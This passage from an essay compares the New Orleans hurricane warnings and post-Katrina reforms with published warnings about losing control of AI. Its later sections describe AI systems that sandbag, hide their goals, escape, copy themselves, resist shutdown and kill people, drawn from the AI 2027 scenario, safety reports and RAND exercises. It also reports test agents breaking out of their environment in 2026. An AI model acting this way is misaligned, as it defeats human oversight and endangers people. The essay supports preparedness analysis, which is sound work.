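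Foreseeability had no formal role here, because the accusation depended on what Pou had done and intended. Her supporters argued that the authorities were prosecuting a doctor for what happened in a hospital they had failed to evacuate. The Hurricane Pam planners had known that evacuating hospitals would be a problem but had not solved it. This may have made the grand jurors more sympathetic to Pou, but they met in secret and gave no reasons.

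The hospital's owner, Tenet Healthcare, faced a civil suit over its preparations for flooding and power cuts, and agreed in 2011 to settle for $25 million. The settlement was not a finding of fault. Tenet had more reason to settle than the Corps did because it could not rely on the federal immunities.

### Barriers that protect only governments

The 1928 flood immunity and the discretionary-function exception protect the federal government. A private company that built a weak floodwall could not avoid a negligence claim by showing that it had weighed safety against cost. Evidence that it knew about the danger and chose to save money would usually weaken its defense. The same applies to private AI developers, including those sued in 2026, although a company working for the government can sometimes share the government's immunity.

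Any defendant, including a company, can argue that it had no duty to the victim, that it took reasonable care or that something else caused the harm. Washington Group International, a contractor that had excavated land beside the Industrial Canal for the Corps, went to trial over the floodwalls that failed there. Duval ruled for the company and the government in 2013 because the plaintiffs had not proved that the digging caused the failures. He had harshly criticised the Corps in earlier cases, so his ruling is good evidence that a claim can fail for lack of proof of causation, even when immunity plays no part.

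Duval dismissed the claims because the Corps had legal immunity, but in the same order he held it morally responsible for the canal floodwalls. Supporters of immunity can reply that voters and Congress, rather than judges, should punish bad decisions about public works. Political punishment was a weak substitute for legal liability in New Orleans, since Healy and Malhotra had found that voters gave presidents almost no credit for preparing for disasters.

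## What reforms followed, and did they do what the warnings had asked?

After Katrina, Congress reorganised FEMA and paid for new flood defences around New Orleans, while Louisiana merged local levee boards and set up a state authority for the coast. Most of these reforms addressed failures that investigators found after the storm. Before 2005, journalists had given the most attention to rebuilding the marshes with river sediment. Louisiana began its largest project of that kind in 2023 and cancelled it two years later.

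### Changing policy and learning from a disaster

Katrina was a focusing event, meaning a sudden, harmful and widely noticed event that moves a problem up the political agenda. Thomas Birkland, a political scientist who studies how governments respond to such events, distinguishes policy change from policy learning (Reiners, 2007, *Review of Lessons of Disaster*). A government changes policy whenever it passes a law or reorganises an agency, but it learns only if policymakers take in new information and use it.

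Birkland's *Lessons of Disaster* (2006) gives the example of mitigation, which means reducing damage before a disaster happens. Congress created a mitigation grant programme in 1988, but it paid out only after a disaster. Until mid-1996, it received less than 2% of what the government spent on general disaster relief. Birkland concluded that Congress had written mitigation into law without changing how officials behaved, because immediate relief still brought larger political benefits. Healy and Malhotra's later study of presidential elections supports this explanation.

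Official reports on a disaster can also be a substitute for learning. In *Disasters, Lessons Learned, and Fantasy Documents* (2009), Birkland argues that officials often write these reports to prove that someone in authority has "done something", and that the reports are generally not about the real causes. Learning is harder to demonstrate, partly because a comparable disaster may not happen for decades. But in a 2013 summary for the Scholars Strategy Network, Birkland wrote that governments can learn even in the rush after a disaster if they design their investigations to avoid the usual pitfalls.

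The table sets the main reforms after Katrina beside the closest earlier warning or proposal.

| Reform | Closest warning or proposal before the storm | What came from the storm and the inquiries |
|---|---|---|
| Gates on the three drainage canals | The Corps had recommended gates on two of them | Gates on all three, with new pumps beside them |
| Surge barrier east of the city | Critics had warned about the funnel between two shipping channels | A wall across the funnel |
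| Stronger floodwalls | None in the main public warnings | Engineers' findings on why the old walls broke |
| Merger of levee boards | None in the main articles | Anger at divided responsibility |
| State coastal authority | Coast 2050, the $14 billion restoration plan | One agency for both marshes and levees |
| FEMA reform law of 2006 | FEMA staff had warned about untrained teams and the loss of preparedness work | Rules on leadership, supplies and FEMA's independence |

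### The new levees and gates

The Corps spent about $14.5 billion on the new defences, which run for roughly 130 miles around the metropolitan area. East of the city, a 1.8-mile wall closes the funnel, and since 2009 a rock dam has blocked the Mississippi River Gulf Outlet. The last major pieces, finished in 2018, were permanent gates and pumping stations at the mouths of the drainage canals. The stations pump rainwater past the closed gates into the lake, which removed the local boards' main objection to gates.

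The Corps also replaced many of its I-walls with T-walls, which have a wide concrete base on piles driven deep into the ground. None of the main warnings before Katrina had described a wall failing in weak soil, so they could not have suggested this change. In 2007 Congress began requiring outside experts to review the Corps' largest projects, a check that Seed and colleagues thought would have caught many of the original errors. These changes are the clearest case of learning after Katrina, since engineers learned why the walls had failed and then built different ones.

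Mark Fischetti, who wrote the 2001 warning in *Scientific American*, believes officials finally listened to the scientists. In February 2006 he published a map of three plans. The smallest was a ring of levees and gates around New Orleans, the next was a 440-mile levee reaching halfway to Texas, and the largest was an outer shield along the coast, like the one in the Netherlands. As the Corps was completing its work, Fischetti wrote on the Scientific American blog that the new defences were hard to tell apart from the ring on his map.

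The resemblance is weak evidence that the design came from the original warnings, because Fischetti's map appeared six months after Katrina. He based it on interviews with scientists, engineers and officials, including the Corps' district commander, and on proposals that private engineering firms had shown him, so it partly reflected what the people in charge were already considering. In his 2001 article, he had asked mainly for river sediment, rebuilt barrier islands and gates across the straits into Lake Pontchartrain, and the Corps did not build those gates. The canal gates, which engineers had long recommended, are better evidence that old advice influenced the reforms.

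According to Fischetti's 2006 article, the Army Corps of Engineers' district commander agreed with other experts that the city needed protection against Category 5 storms. Congress chose a lower standard. Three of the experts, including Hassan Mashriqui of LSU, wanted a federally run consortium to manage the work because they considered the Corps too slow and too exposed to politics, but the Corps kept the job.

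The new defences should keep out a 100-year surge, one with a 1% chance in any given year. The chance of at least one larger surge in 50 years is about 40%. The federal flood insurance programme uses the same 100-year threshold to decide whether a levee protects the land behind it. On paper the standard is lower than the Corps' old 300-year rating for the lakefront levees, but after Katrina the Corps recalculated the risk with newer models and built higher. It also armoured many levees so that a larger surge could flow over them without breaching them.

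Many people also live outside the ring. Scientific American's *Protecting New Orleans five years after Hurricane Katrina* said in 2010 that the delta south of the city would remain vulnerable.

### Hurricane Ida as a test

Hurricane Ida came ashore in Louisiana on 29 August 2021, exactly 16 years after Katrina. It was a Category 4 storm with winds of 150 miles an hour, stronger than Katrina's at landfall. The new defences kept the surge out of New Orleans, and none of the levees or floodwalls in the ring broke.

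LaPlace, a town west of the ring, flooded badly. Its residents had waited decades for a levee, which the Corps was only starting to build. In New Orleans the main problem was electricity. All eight transmission lines into the city failed, and several residents died of heat during the power cut.

Ida was only a partial test of the levees. Its centre passed west of the city, and the surge against the eastern barrier was much lower than Katrina's. No large volume of water ran over the armoured levees, so their ability to survive overtopping remains unproven. Still, the canal gates worked as engineers had intended, and the floodwalls on the drainage canals no longer had to hold back the lake.

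Ida also did not test whether the city could evacuate everyone. After Katrina, New Orleans set up pick-up points for people without cars, an arrangement the Hurricane Pam planners had not finished. Before Hurricane Gustav in 2008, the city moved about 18,000 people out by bus and train. But Ida grew from a tropical depression to a Category 4 hurricane in three days, and Mayor LaToya Cantrell said there was no time for a mandatory evacuation of the area inside the levees. Joseph Suhayda of LSU had worried most about this kind of storm. The new levees made staying much safer, but if a stronger surge had arrived on the same schedule, most people without cars would still have been in the city.

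### Sinking walls

New Orleans is still sinking, and its new defences are sinking with it. In 2019 the Corps warned that, without further work, the defences could fall below the 100-year standard as early as 2023 because of sinking ground and rising seas. In 2025 researchers at Tulane University reported from satellite radar measurements that some floodwalls were sinking by as much as 28 millimetres a year, or about 11 inches a decade. Before Katrina, engineers had estimated that the city's ground was sinking by an average of about 7 inches a decade.

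The fastest-sinking walls are not typical of the whole ring, and satellites measure movement rather than strength. Crews can raise an earth levee by adding clay, though raising a concrete wall is harder. The problem is largely maintenance, which someone has to pay for every few years, without a disaster to draw attention to it. McQuaid and Schleifstein warned in 2002 that levees were losing height in the same way.

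### Levee boards and the coast

Before Katrina, separate levee boards looked after different parts of the metropolitan area, and the Orleans board also ran marinas and an airport. In September 2006, Louisiana voters approved by a large majority a constitutional amendment that placed the boards under two regional authorities, one on each side of the Mississippi. Most of the new members had to have experience in engineering or other relevant fields.

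The main warnings had said little about the levee boards. The boards' merger resulted more from public anger after the flood and from the Berkeley team's claim, which two of its members later retracted, that local quarrels had kept gates from being built on the canals. The case for the merger therefore relied partly on a mistaken history. Merging the boards was still reasonable, given the confusion in 2005 over who should close the breaches.

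The state had made the eastern authority's board more expert, but the governor could still change who sat on it. In 2013 the authority sued nearly 100 oil and gas companies, arguing that their canals had destroyed marshes that protected the levees. Governor Bobby Jindal opposed the suit and replaced some of the board members who supported it. Federal courts dismissed the case.

Louisiana created the Coastal Protection and Restoration Authority in late 2005 to manage flood protection and coastal restoration under a single plan. The 2023 edition of that plan proposes $50 billion of work over 50 years. Experts had proposed restoration before Katrina, but much of the money for it came from BP after the Deepwater Horizon oil spill of 2010.

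The authority's largest restoration project was the Mid-Barataria Sediment Diversion, a gated channel that would have let muddy river water through the levee to build land in the marshes southwest of the city. Fischetti's experts had asked for channels like this in 2001. Construction of the project, which was to cost about $3 billion, began in August 2023. Governor Jeff Landry objected to the expense and to the harm fresh water would do to shrimp and oyster fisheries. The state cancelled the project in July 2025, after spending more than $500 million. In October it dropped a second diversion, Mid-Breton, on the other side of the river.

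The diversion would probably have done little to stop another Katrina. Planners expected it to build or maintain about 20 square miles of land over 50 years, while Louisiana had lost an average of 27 square miles a year in the seven decades before the storm. Mashriqui had concluded by 2006 that the older wetland plans "would not have stopped Katrina", because the water came through the lake and the shipping channels. Supporters valued the diversion because it would have kept supplying sediment, whereas dredged marsh starts to sink as soon as it is built. The state still builds marshes and restores barrier islands by dredging.

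### The 2006 FEMA law

The Post-Katrina Emergency Management Reform Act (the Post-Katrina Act) became law on 4 October 2006, as part of the homeland security budget. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Emergency Management Policy Changes After Hurricane Katrina*, a summary from March 2007, describes it as a response to the findings of the inquiries. Its main provisions were:

- FEMA regained most of the preparedness work that DHS had taken away.
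- FEMA stayed inside DHS, but as a distinct entity, like the Coast Guard. The DHS secretary may not substantially reduce its functions or its ability to perform them.
- FEMA's head must have demonstrated ability in emergency management and at least five years of executive experience.
- FEMA must keep its response teams staffed and ready, store equipment in at least 11 places and be able to track supplies on their way to a disaster.
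- Once the president has declared an emergency, federal agencies can send life-saving help without waiting for a specific request from the state.

Several of these provisions match earlier warnings from Michael Brown and FEMA's field coordinators. Despite these warnings, Congress approved separating preparation from response in 2005, then reversed the decision a year later. Brown's argument against the separation had not changed, so the flood and the inquiries are the best explanation for the reversal. The rule on qualifications was a response to Brown himself, who had worked for an Arabian horse association before joining FEMA in 2001.

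Birkland, in *Disasters, Catastrophes, and Policy Failure in the Homeland Security Era* (2009), thought the reforms had not gone far enough. He argued that Congress had drawn the wrong lesson from the September 11 attacks when it moved FEMA into DHS, because emergency workers in New York and at the Pentagon had performed reasonably well. A focusing event can therefore lead to a reform that has little to do with what went wrong. Birkland wanted FEMA taken out of DHS and mitigation made one of its main goals, but he believed the chance for major change after Katrina had passed.

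In 2006 Congress ordered FEMA to fix how it tracked supplies, but the agency still could not do so reliably when Hurricane Maria struck Puerto Rico in 2017. In 2020 the DHS inspector general reported that FEMA had lost track of about 38% of its shipments to the island, worth an estimated $257 million.

### The Katrina Declaration

In January 2025, President Donald Trump threatened to abolish FEMA. Cameron Hamilton, the agency's acting head, publicly opposed the idea and lost his job.

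On 25 August 2025, days before Katrina's 20th anniversary, current and former FEMA employees sent Congress a letter called the Katrina Declaration. They warned that FEMA was adopting practices and leadership structures "that echo the conditions PKEMRA [the Post-Katrina Act] was designed to prevent". According to the text in Stand Up for Science's *FEMA Employees* (2025), Kristi Noem, then the DHS secretary, insisted on personally approving all spending above $100,000. The signatories blamed this rule for delays of up to 72 hours during the deadly floods in Kerrville, Texas, that July. They also objected to staff losses, the transfer of FEMA employees to immigration enforcement, and the end of a grant programme for reducing future disaster damage. They asked Congress to make FEMA an independent, cabinet-level agency.

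The letter eventually had 191 signatories, 155 of them anonymous. The evening after it appeared, DHS put signatories who still worked at FEMA on indefinite leave. Eos (2025) reported that this affected 36 people, but later news reports say 14. The lower figure is more plausible because 36 is the total number who signed by name, including former employees.

FEMA's lawyers concluded that whistleblower law and the First Amendment protected the employees' letter, and recommended no punishment. According to a letter from House Oversight Democrats, the agency reinstated the employees on 25 November but put them back on leave on 1 December. DHS blamed the reinstatement on "bureaucrats acting outside of their authority", according to Arab News' *Trump's new DHS head reverses course, reinstating FEMA workers*. Markwayne Mullin, who had replaced Noem, reinstated them the following spring. The Business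 Journal (2026) reported that at least one of the 14 was back at work on 30 April 2026, eight months after signing.

### Was the law being undone?

The signatories knew the agency well, but they also had jobs and programmes to defend. Auditors and judges later supported some of their main complaints.

The declaration stated that a third of FEMA's full-time staff had left in 2025. The Government Accountability Office counted more than 4,300 departures in the 2025 budget year, about 17% of the whole workforce, and about 2,900 new hires. The two figures cover different groups and periods, so both could be right. *FEMA slashed staff without considering the effects on future disaster response* (Newhouse, 2026) reported that the auditors also found FEMA had no strategic plan for how many people it needed.

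In December 2025 a federal judge in Massachusetts ruled that FEMA had unlawfully ended the grant programme, according to Bloomberg Government's *FEMA's Gutting of Disaster Mitigation Program Ruled Unlawful*. A FEMA spokesperson replied that DHS had never terminated the programme.

The Post-Katrina Act also required FEMA to have a Senate-confirmed head, but the agency went more than a year and a half without one. On 7 August 2026 the Senate confirmed Hamilton, whom the declaration had listed among the leaders without the legal qualifications for the post. Aoun Angueira (2026), in *Senate confirms Hamilton to lead FEMA*, took the nomination as a sign that Trump might be giving up on abolishing FEMA, though the administration still promised drastic changes to disaster policy.

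The strongest support for the declaration came on 11 September 2026, when Judge Susan Illston ruled, in a suit by labour unions, that DHS had violated the Post-Katrina Act by telling FEMA to plan for a 50% cut in staff. Senior DHS officials had given that instruction late in 2025, over the objections of FEMA supervisors. The Act left staffing decisions to FEMA and barred DHS from substantially reducing the agency's functions. Illston wrote that the 50% figure looked "as if pulled from thin air", according to ABC News' *Federal judge rules Trump DHS plan for 50% FEMA staffing cuts* (2026).

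Without the 2006 Act, the unions would have had a much weaker case. But by the time of the ruling, DHS had changed leaders and the agency had rehired some of the people it had dismissed, so the Act was at most part of the reason the full cut never took place. Illston ordered no specific remedy and told the two sides to work one out.

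## Which AI warnings are on record, and how like the New Orleans warnings are they?

The New Orleans warnings were specific enough to check against Katrina. Some published AI warnings could be checked against events in the same way, but others make few definite claims.

### AI 2027

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), the most detailed warning, is a month-by-month story about a fictional American company, OpenBrain, that uses AI to speed up its own AI research. Daniel Kokotajlo used to work at OpenAI, and the group drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people.

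In training, OpenBrain mainly rewards its systems for succeeding at difficult tasks, and outside a few narrow areas it cannot tell an honest answer from one that only looks honest. As a result, by September 2027 its latest system, Agent-4, is misaligned, meaning that its goals differ from those the company tried to give it. The safety team notices that Agent-4 does better at some safety research when they add random noise to it, as if it had been holding back. But the evidence is circumstantial, and a Chinese rival is only two months behind. A committee of company and government officials votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4, which then designs a successor to serve its own goals.

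| Date in the scenario | Event |
|---|---|
| January 2027 | The safety team finds that Agent-2 might be able to escape, hack into servers and copy itself |
| February 2027 | China steals Agent-2's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model |
| March 2027 | AI matches the best human programmers, at much higher speed |
| August 2027 | AI does the same for AI research |
| October 2027 | An insider leaks the safety team's memo to *The New York Times* |
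| December 2027 | AI is much better than the best humans at every mental task (superintelligence) |
| 2028 | AI advises most senior officials, enters the armed forces and runs robot factories |
| 2029 | The US and China replace their systems with a joint successor, which is also misaligned |
| Mid-2030 | The successor kills almost everyone with biological weapons |

The dates in AI 2027 are uncertain. In a note added in November 2025, the group explained that 2027 had been their single most likely year for artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do any intellectual work a person can. Their median estimates were somewhat later. They also thought it plausible that the progress described for 2027 could happen up to five times faster or slower, taking anywhere from ten weeks to five years.

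The scenario has a second ending, in which the committee slows down and humans stay in control, but the group did not offer either ending as a plan. In July 2026 the group published a remedy, which according to Axios' *First look* (2026) was an international deal among the major powers, so that superintelligence would arrive over perhaps a decade instead of a single year.

### The expert assessment

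*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026) is closer to an official scientific review. Bengio, Clare and Prunkl summarised the evidence with more than 100 other experts. Twenty-nine countries, the United Nations, the European Union and the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, each nominated an adviser.

The experts describe how people could lose control of AI, but not as a story. This harm could occur if systems become able to evade oversight, carry out long-term plans and resist being shut down, according to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*. They give no date, and their views on the likelihood vary widely. They also recommend no specific policies, as the law firm Trowers & Hamlins noted.

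Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who chairs the report, was more direct in an interview, Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio* (2026). Bengio said some concerns had been "only theoretical until this year", but researchers were now seeing early signs of deception and cheating in real systems. These signs make the mechanism more credible. But the warning still has no date, so it is as hard to disprove as the hurricane warnings were.

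### Warnings from the builders

Sam Altman wrote in February 2015 that superhuman AI was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity", and helped to found OpenAI later that year. In May 2023 Altman, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, on a level with pandemics and nuclear war. The statement gives no mechanism, date or probability, and proposes no specific measures. Altman had proposed one two weeks earlier, when he told a Senate subcommittee that the government should license the most powerful models.

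In September 2025, Amodei gave a 25% chance that things would go "really, really badly". He didn't set a deadline or define "badly", so nobody can score the forecast.

Company leaders have been much more precise about when the technology will arrive. By April 2025 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had all predicted AGI within five years. A table in *Situational Awareness*, a scorecard of another writer's AI forecasts, lists Hassabis as giving AGI about a 50% chance by 2030 and Elon Musk of xAI as expecting it by the end of 2026. Musk's date comes first, but people define AGI so differently that they may not agree on whether he was right. These are also forecasts of a product, which most of the forecasters expect to do a great deal of good. They resemble a forecast of warm water in the Gulf, which can strengthen a hurricane, more than the New Orleans warnings of a flood.

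### Rehearsals for an AI emergency

Several groups have held exercises that resemble Hurricane Pam on a much smaller scale. Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025), in *Infinite Potential*, describe one called Robot Insurgency, which the American research organisation RAND ran four times from spring 2025. In each run, eleven to fourteen people played the president's senior national security advisers. They first learned that a cyberattack on driverless cars, drones, and water and power systems had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and that nobody knew who was behind it. In the second half, set a week later, they learned that the attackers were AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks by themselves. The agents had spread through computer systems worldwide and were taking over factories, and nobody controlled them or knew their goals.

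Fifty people took part in total. Seventeen were current or former US officials, seven of whom had held top posts, and the other 33 were analysts from RAND and elsewhere.

The players' main problem was working out whom to respond to. If China had launched the attack, they considered it an act of war and wanted to get ahead of Chinese moves in places such as the Taiwan Strait. If the agents were acting alone, the players needed China's help to lock down networks. They could hardly do both, but they found some steps that would help in either case, such as isolating infected data centres and strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure.

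The players also thought the government was poorly equipped to shut down particular robots, vehicles or plants, and did not know which infrastructure to unplug first. They wanted backup systems, a private channel to China and a plan written before the crisis. One group pointed out that the agents would probably have compromised the telephone and internet networks, so officials would need another way to talk to each other.

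RAND later ran a different exercise for senior officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France, developed with the UK AI Security Institute and Mila, a Canadian research institute. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports that 15 to 20 people in each country played cabinet ministers. In the scenario, criminals were using a fictional AI model, FlowGPT, for large-scale cyberattacks. Then a competitor released an equally capable model that anyone could download and run, which left the ministers with much less leverage.

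In the story, the officials had no agreed threshold for calling the attacks a national crisis, so they spent time debating what they were facing. They also had to rely on the developer to tell them how dangerous its model was. Their own government had funded that developer, and acting against it meant admitting a mistake. In New Orleans, the Army Corps of Engineers was similarly the main source of information about the strength of levees it had built.

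Participants in an April 2025 exercise in Washington dealt with a possible loss of control at a leading AI company. One of them, Peter Huang, said afterwards that there was "no plan, no manual" for any of the situations they had faced, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Responding to the Unknown* (2025).

Hurricane Pam was far more thorough than Robot Insurgency. Pam lasted eight days and produced a draft response plan, while a run of Robot Insurgency took two hours, required no preparation and produced a list of things the players wished they had. The AI exercises did better in their choice of participants, because RAND recruited some people who had held the kind of job they were playing, while the most senior officials did not take part in Pam.

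### Written plans and what governments have done

In a 2025 RAND report, *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, Somani, Friedman and colleagues found that governments had no common framework for analysing the danger of losing control of an AI system, and that nobody had set a clear threshold for an emergency response. They recommended a shared definition of loss of control, regular training exercises at AI companies and protection for whistleblowers. They also warned that containment might fail if an AI system gained control of enough resources before anyone noticed.

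Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, wrote the *Loss of Control Playbook*. They found that even the two definitions with the broadest backing disagree about which outcomes count. To sort this out, they took 12 scenarios from the literature and ranked each by how much harm it would do and how hard it would be to stop. The result was three categories:

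- Deviation is easy to contain and causes too little damage to count as a national-level event under the thresholds that the Department of Homeland Security uses.
- Bounded loss of control causes great damage, and people can contain it only with difficulty and perhaps at great cost.
- Strict loss of control is permanent, and the example they give is human extinction.

Most of their advice is about prevention. Because researchers understand little about which abilities make a system dangerous, they recommend limiting where people use it, which tools it can reach and what it may do without permission. They also call for emergency response plans that officials can easily put into effect. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) similarly divides the serious cases into those where regaining control would be extremely costly and those where it would be impossible. A response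 plan comes too late in the impossible cases, so the only useful preparation is to make society harder for an AI system to attack.

Some governments have started to treat AI as a possible cause of emergencies. China's National Emergency Response Plan of February 2025 lists "artificial intelligence security" incidents alongside earthquakes and epidemics, according to *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025). California's Senate Bill 53 requires developers of the most advanced AI to report loss of control as a critical safety incident, and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI asks them to assess and reduce that risk. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for adding AI to the government's playbooks for cyber incidents.

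It is hard to credit the exercises for any of this, because China's plan came before all of them and the published accounts do not name a government that wrote a response plan as a result. The Californian and European rules also mainly impose duties on companies, and do not settle who would disconnect a power plant, the kind of question RAND's players could not answer. In November 2025 the Washington think tank CNAS (2025) was still urging the US government to prepare to respond quickly.

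Katrina is a reason not to expect too much from a threshold alone, because Chertoff could have invoked the federal plan's catastrophe annex before landfall but did not.

### Comparing the two cases

No published work seems to compare Katrina with an AI catastrophe in detail. Richard Clarke and R.P. Eddy come closest in their 2017 book *Warnings*, which covers Katrina as a past disaster and AI as a possible future one. According to Garber's 2017 review, *Warnings Finding Cassandras to Stop Catastrophes*, they propose 24 factors for judging whether people are wrongly ignoring an expert. Two of these are that the predicted event has never happened before and that responsibility is spread among many decision-makers. The first fits AI much better than New Orleans, which had flooded before, while the second fits both.

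In a talk reported by MIT News, Clarke said he counts only warnings from recognised experts who have studied the data, and he gave the New Orleans warnings as an example. Other writers have looked elsewhere for AI's precedents. *Precedents for the Unprecedented* compares a superintelligence to the British settlers who colonised Australia, an analogy about power that has little to do with warnings.

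The comparison in this table is therefore original.

| Feature | Flood in New Orleans | Loss of control over AI |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier cases | Several, including Betsy in 1965 | No catastrophe so far |
| Mechanism | Agreed, apart from how the walls would fail | Several rival accounts |
| Yearly chance | Roughly 1 in 100 to 1 in 300 | No agreed figure |
| Date | None | A year in some scenarios, none in most warnings |
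| Telling that it has happened | Easy | Possibly hard |
| People giving the warning | Scientists, journalists, planners, some of the levee builders | Researchers, and the heads of companies that build AI |
| Speed of the final stage | Days | Hours to years, depending on the scenario |
| Inquiry afterwards | Several | None in the worst scenarios |

The biggest difference is that AI researchers have no past cases of loss of control from which to calculate a rate. Engineers in New Orleans could measure the height of a levee, and they had a century of storms to feed into their models. The Corps and its critics were arguing about a few feet of water when they disagreed over the eastern levees, whereas AI researchers disagree about whether loss of control is likely at all.

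The AI scenarios also contradict one another. The Future of Life Institute's *Catastrophic AI Scenarios* includes one in which AI helps to escalate a nuclear crisis and another in which people gradually hand over the economy and politics to AI until they have lost control. The second doesn't require any AI system to plot against people, but such a plot is central to AI 2027. These are different disasters and call for different precautions. A test that detects a scheming model, for example, would not stop a society from willingly handing over its decisions.

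An AI warning could come true without everyone agreeing that it had. Everyone in New Orleans knew that a hurricane had struck, and although engineers argued for years about why particular floodwalls broke, they could examine the soil. The players in Robot Insurgency did not know for the first half whether they were facing AI agents, terrorists or China. An AI company might also describe a real loss of control as an ordinary software fault, or a government might blame a foreign enemy.

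### People who warn about what they build

Altman and Amodei warn about AI while competing to build it. Sceptics suspect the warnings are advertising, because saying a product could end the world implies that it is powerful. Others think the two men sincerely believe that somebody will build it anyway, so careful people should build it first. Altman's 2015 warning came before OpenAI existed, which is slight evidence against the advertising explanation.

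New Orleans had a partial equivalent in the Corps engineers who warned publicly about a city their own agency was protecting. Unlike the Corps, which did not make hurricanes, AI companies are making the hazard they describe and could reduce it by building more slowly. Their warnings are therefore more useful as evidence of what they knew, but harder to take at face value as appeals for someone else to act.

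The AI warnings also share people, as the New Orleans articles did, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. Bengio recommended *AI 2027*, chairs the International AI Safety Report and founded Mila, which helped develop the European exercises. Stephen Clare co-wrote both the report on those exercises and the International AI Safety Report. Donors who support a lot of AI safety work, including Open Philanthropy and Jaan Tallinn, helped fund RAND's Robot Insurgency study.

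False alarms are a problem for AI warnings, as they were for evacuation orders in New Orleans. In the AI 2027 ending in which OpenBrain keeps going, people stop listening to safety researchers because the disasters they predicted, such as bioweapons attacks and stock market crashes, never happened. Stix and colleagues also worry about "crying wolf", which they blame on definitions vague enough to cover minor incidents.

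This also makes the scenario hard to test. It includes years of calm and prosperity before the AI turns on people, so a quiet 2028 would be consistent with both the scenario and the sceptics' view. Residents of New Orleans, by contrast, could learn something from a storm that the levees kept out.

No inquiry like the three into Katrina in 2006 could follow the worst AI scenarios, because if everyone dies, nobody can compare the event with the predictions, assign blame or build better defences. People can therefore check these warnings only against the early stages of the predicted disasters or against smaller disasters. Humanity's survival so far is weak evidence about the risk of extinction, because nobody would be around to record the opposite.

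### Would some scenario match by chance?

A sceptic can object that people have published so many AI disaster scenarios that one is bound to resemble whatever goes wrong. If each scenario independently had a 5% chance of roughly matching some later event by luck, the chance of at least one match among n scenarios would be 1 − 0.95ⁿ. That is 46% for the 12 scenarios that Stix and colleagues ranked, and 92% for 50. After a disaster, people would quote the scenario that matched and forget the rest, and hindsight bias would make the match look closer than it was.

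In *Book review* (2018), Bayesian Investor thinks Clarke and Eddy are better than average at choosing which warnings to take seriously, but is not convinced that *Warnings* explains how they do it. Without that explanation, their skill is hard to distinguish from luck or hindsight.

A rough resemblance between a scenario and a later event should not count as a match. If a match requires five separate details, each with a one in five chance of being right by luck, one scenario has a 1 in 3,125 chance of matching. With 50 such scenarios, the chance that any of them matches is still only about 1.6%. The true figure would be higher because real details are not independent. For example, a model that hacks well is also more likely to escape. Requiring several specific details still makes a lucky match less likely, provided someone lists them before the event.

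The mechanism is the most useful detail to check, because most of the people who predicted the Katrina flood were wrong about how the water would get in. Suppose criminals used a downloaded model to shut down a power grid. Newspapers might call it the AI disaster that experts had predicted. It would closely resemble the European exercise, but it would not match *AI 2027*, in which nobody orders the system to do harm.

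Two groups have started scoring *AI 2027*. One is the AI Futures Project, which wrote it. The project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (early 2026) estimated that progress on the numerical predictions was running at about 65% of the forecast pace, and that most of the other predictions for 2025 were on schedule. *AI 2027* had predicted that AI would score 85% on a standard programming test by mid-2025, but the best result was 74.5%. The leading company's revenue grew slightly faster than forecast.

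The 65% figure gives each subject equal weight. Averaging the 15 individual predictions gives 75%, mainly because seven of them were about computing power. The authors also conceded that some correct predictions had been easy. One passage was already true when they published it.

The *AI 2027 Tracker*, by a writer with no connection to the scenario's authors, lists 53 predictions. About a year after publication, the writer rated 27 of them as confirmed, ahead of schedule or on track. The writer found that predictions about security and safety were coming true sooner than those about general ability. For example, an Anthropic model found thousands of previously unknown software flaws about a year before the equivalent event in the scenario. The categories leave a lot of room for judgement, though. The writer thought most of the predictions about ability were running late, but rated only four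 of the 53 as behind and put another 13 under "emerging".

A correct prediction is better evidence if someone had publicly expected something else. In 2025, forecasters at FutureSearch studied the models behind the scenario and concluded that superhuman programmers would take longer to arrive, because of research bottlenecks, commercial pressures and government intervention. They found the scenario far-fetched at the time, but a year later thought many of its details were uncomfortably close to reality. Their change of mind is more informative than praise from people who already agreed.

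All these scores cover the opening chapters, which describe how fast AI improves and how companies and governments react. The most important claims, that a system will hide its goals from its makers and later kill them, come near the end. The Hurricane Pam scenario also got many details right, but its estimate of the number of deaths was badly wrong.

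## What happened in 2026 when AI incidents resembled earlier warnings?

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing got out of their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for download. Several writers had already described this kind of behaviour, and by November a state attorney general and a group of nonprofits were citing earlier warnings in court. The incident can show how warnings affect blame, but because the harm was small, it can't show how people would behave after a catastrophe.

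### Would an incident persuade anyone?

In debates on AI, a warning shot is an incident short of catastrophe that could move people to act. Many people who worry about AI have hoped for one, because safety laws often follow accidents.

Some campaigners for a pause in AI development think this hope is misplaced, because people recognise a warning shot only if they already have an explanation for it. Suppose an AI system that runs intensive-care equipment killed several thousand patients. The news would come out one hospital at a time. One hospital might blame a power cut, another might blame a faulty software update, and a bereaved family might suspect murder. By the time investigators found the cause, many people would have accepted another explanation or lost interest. On this view, an incident's effect depends mostly on what people learned about the risk beforehand.

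Gwern, a pseudonymous writer on AI, considers the idea of a warning shot circular, since people call an event a warning shot only once it has convinced them. Nothing terrible happens in a warning shot, so people can dismiss it if they want to. The near miss of Hurricane Georges in 1998 was ambiguous in the same way.

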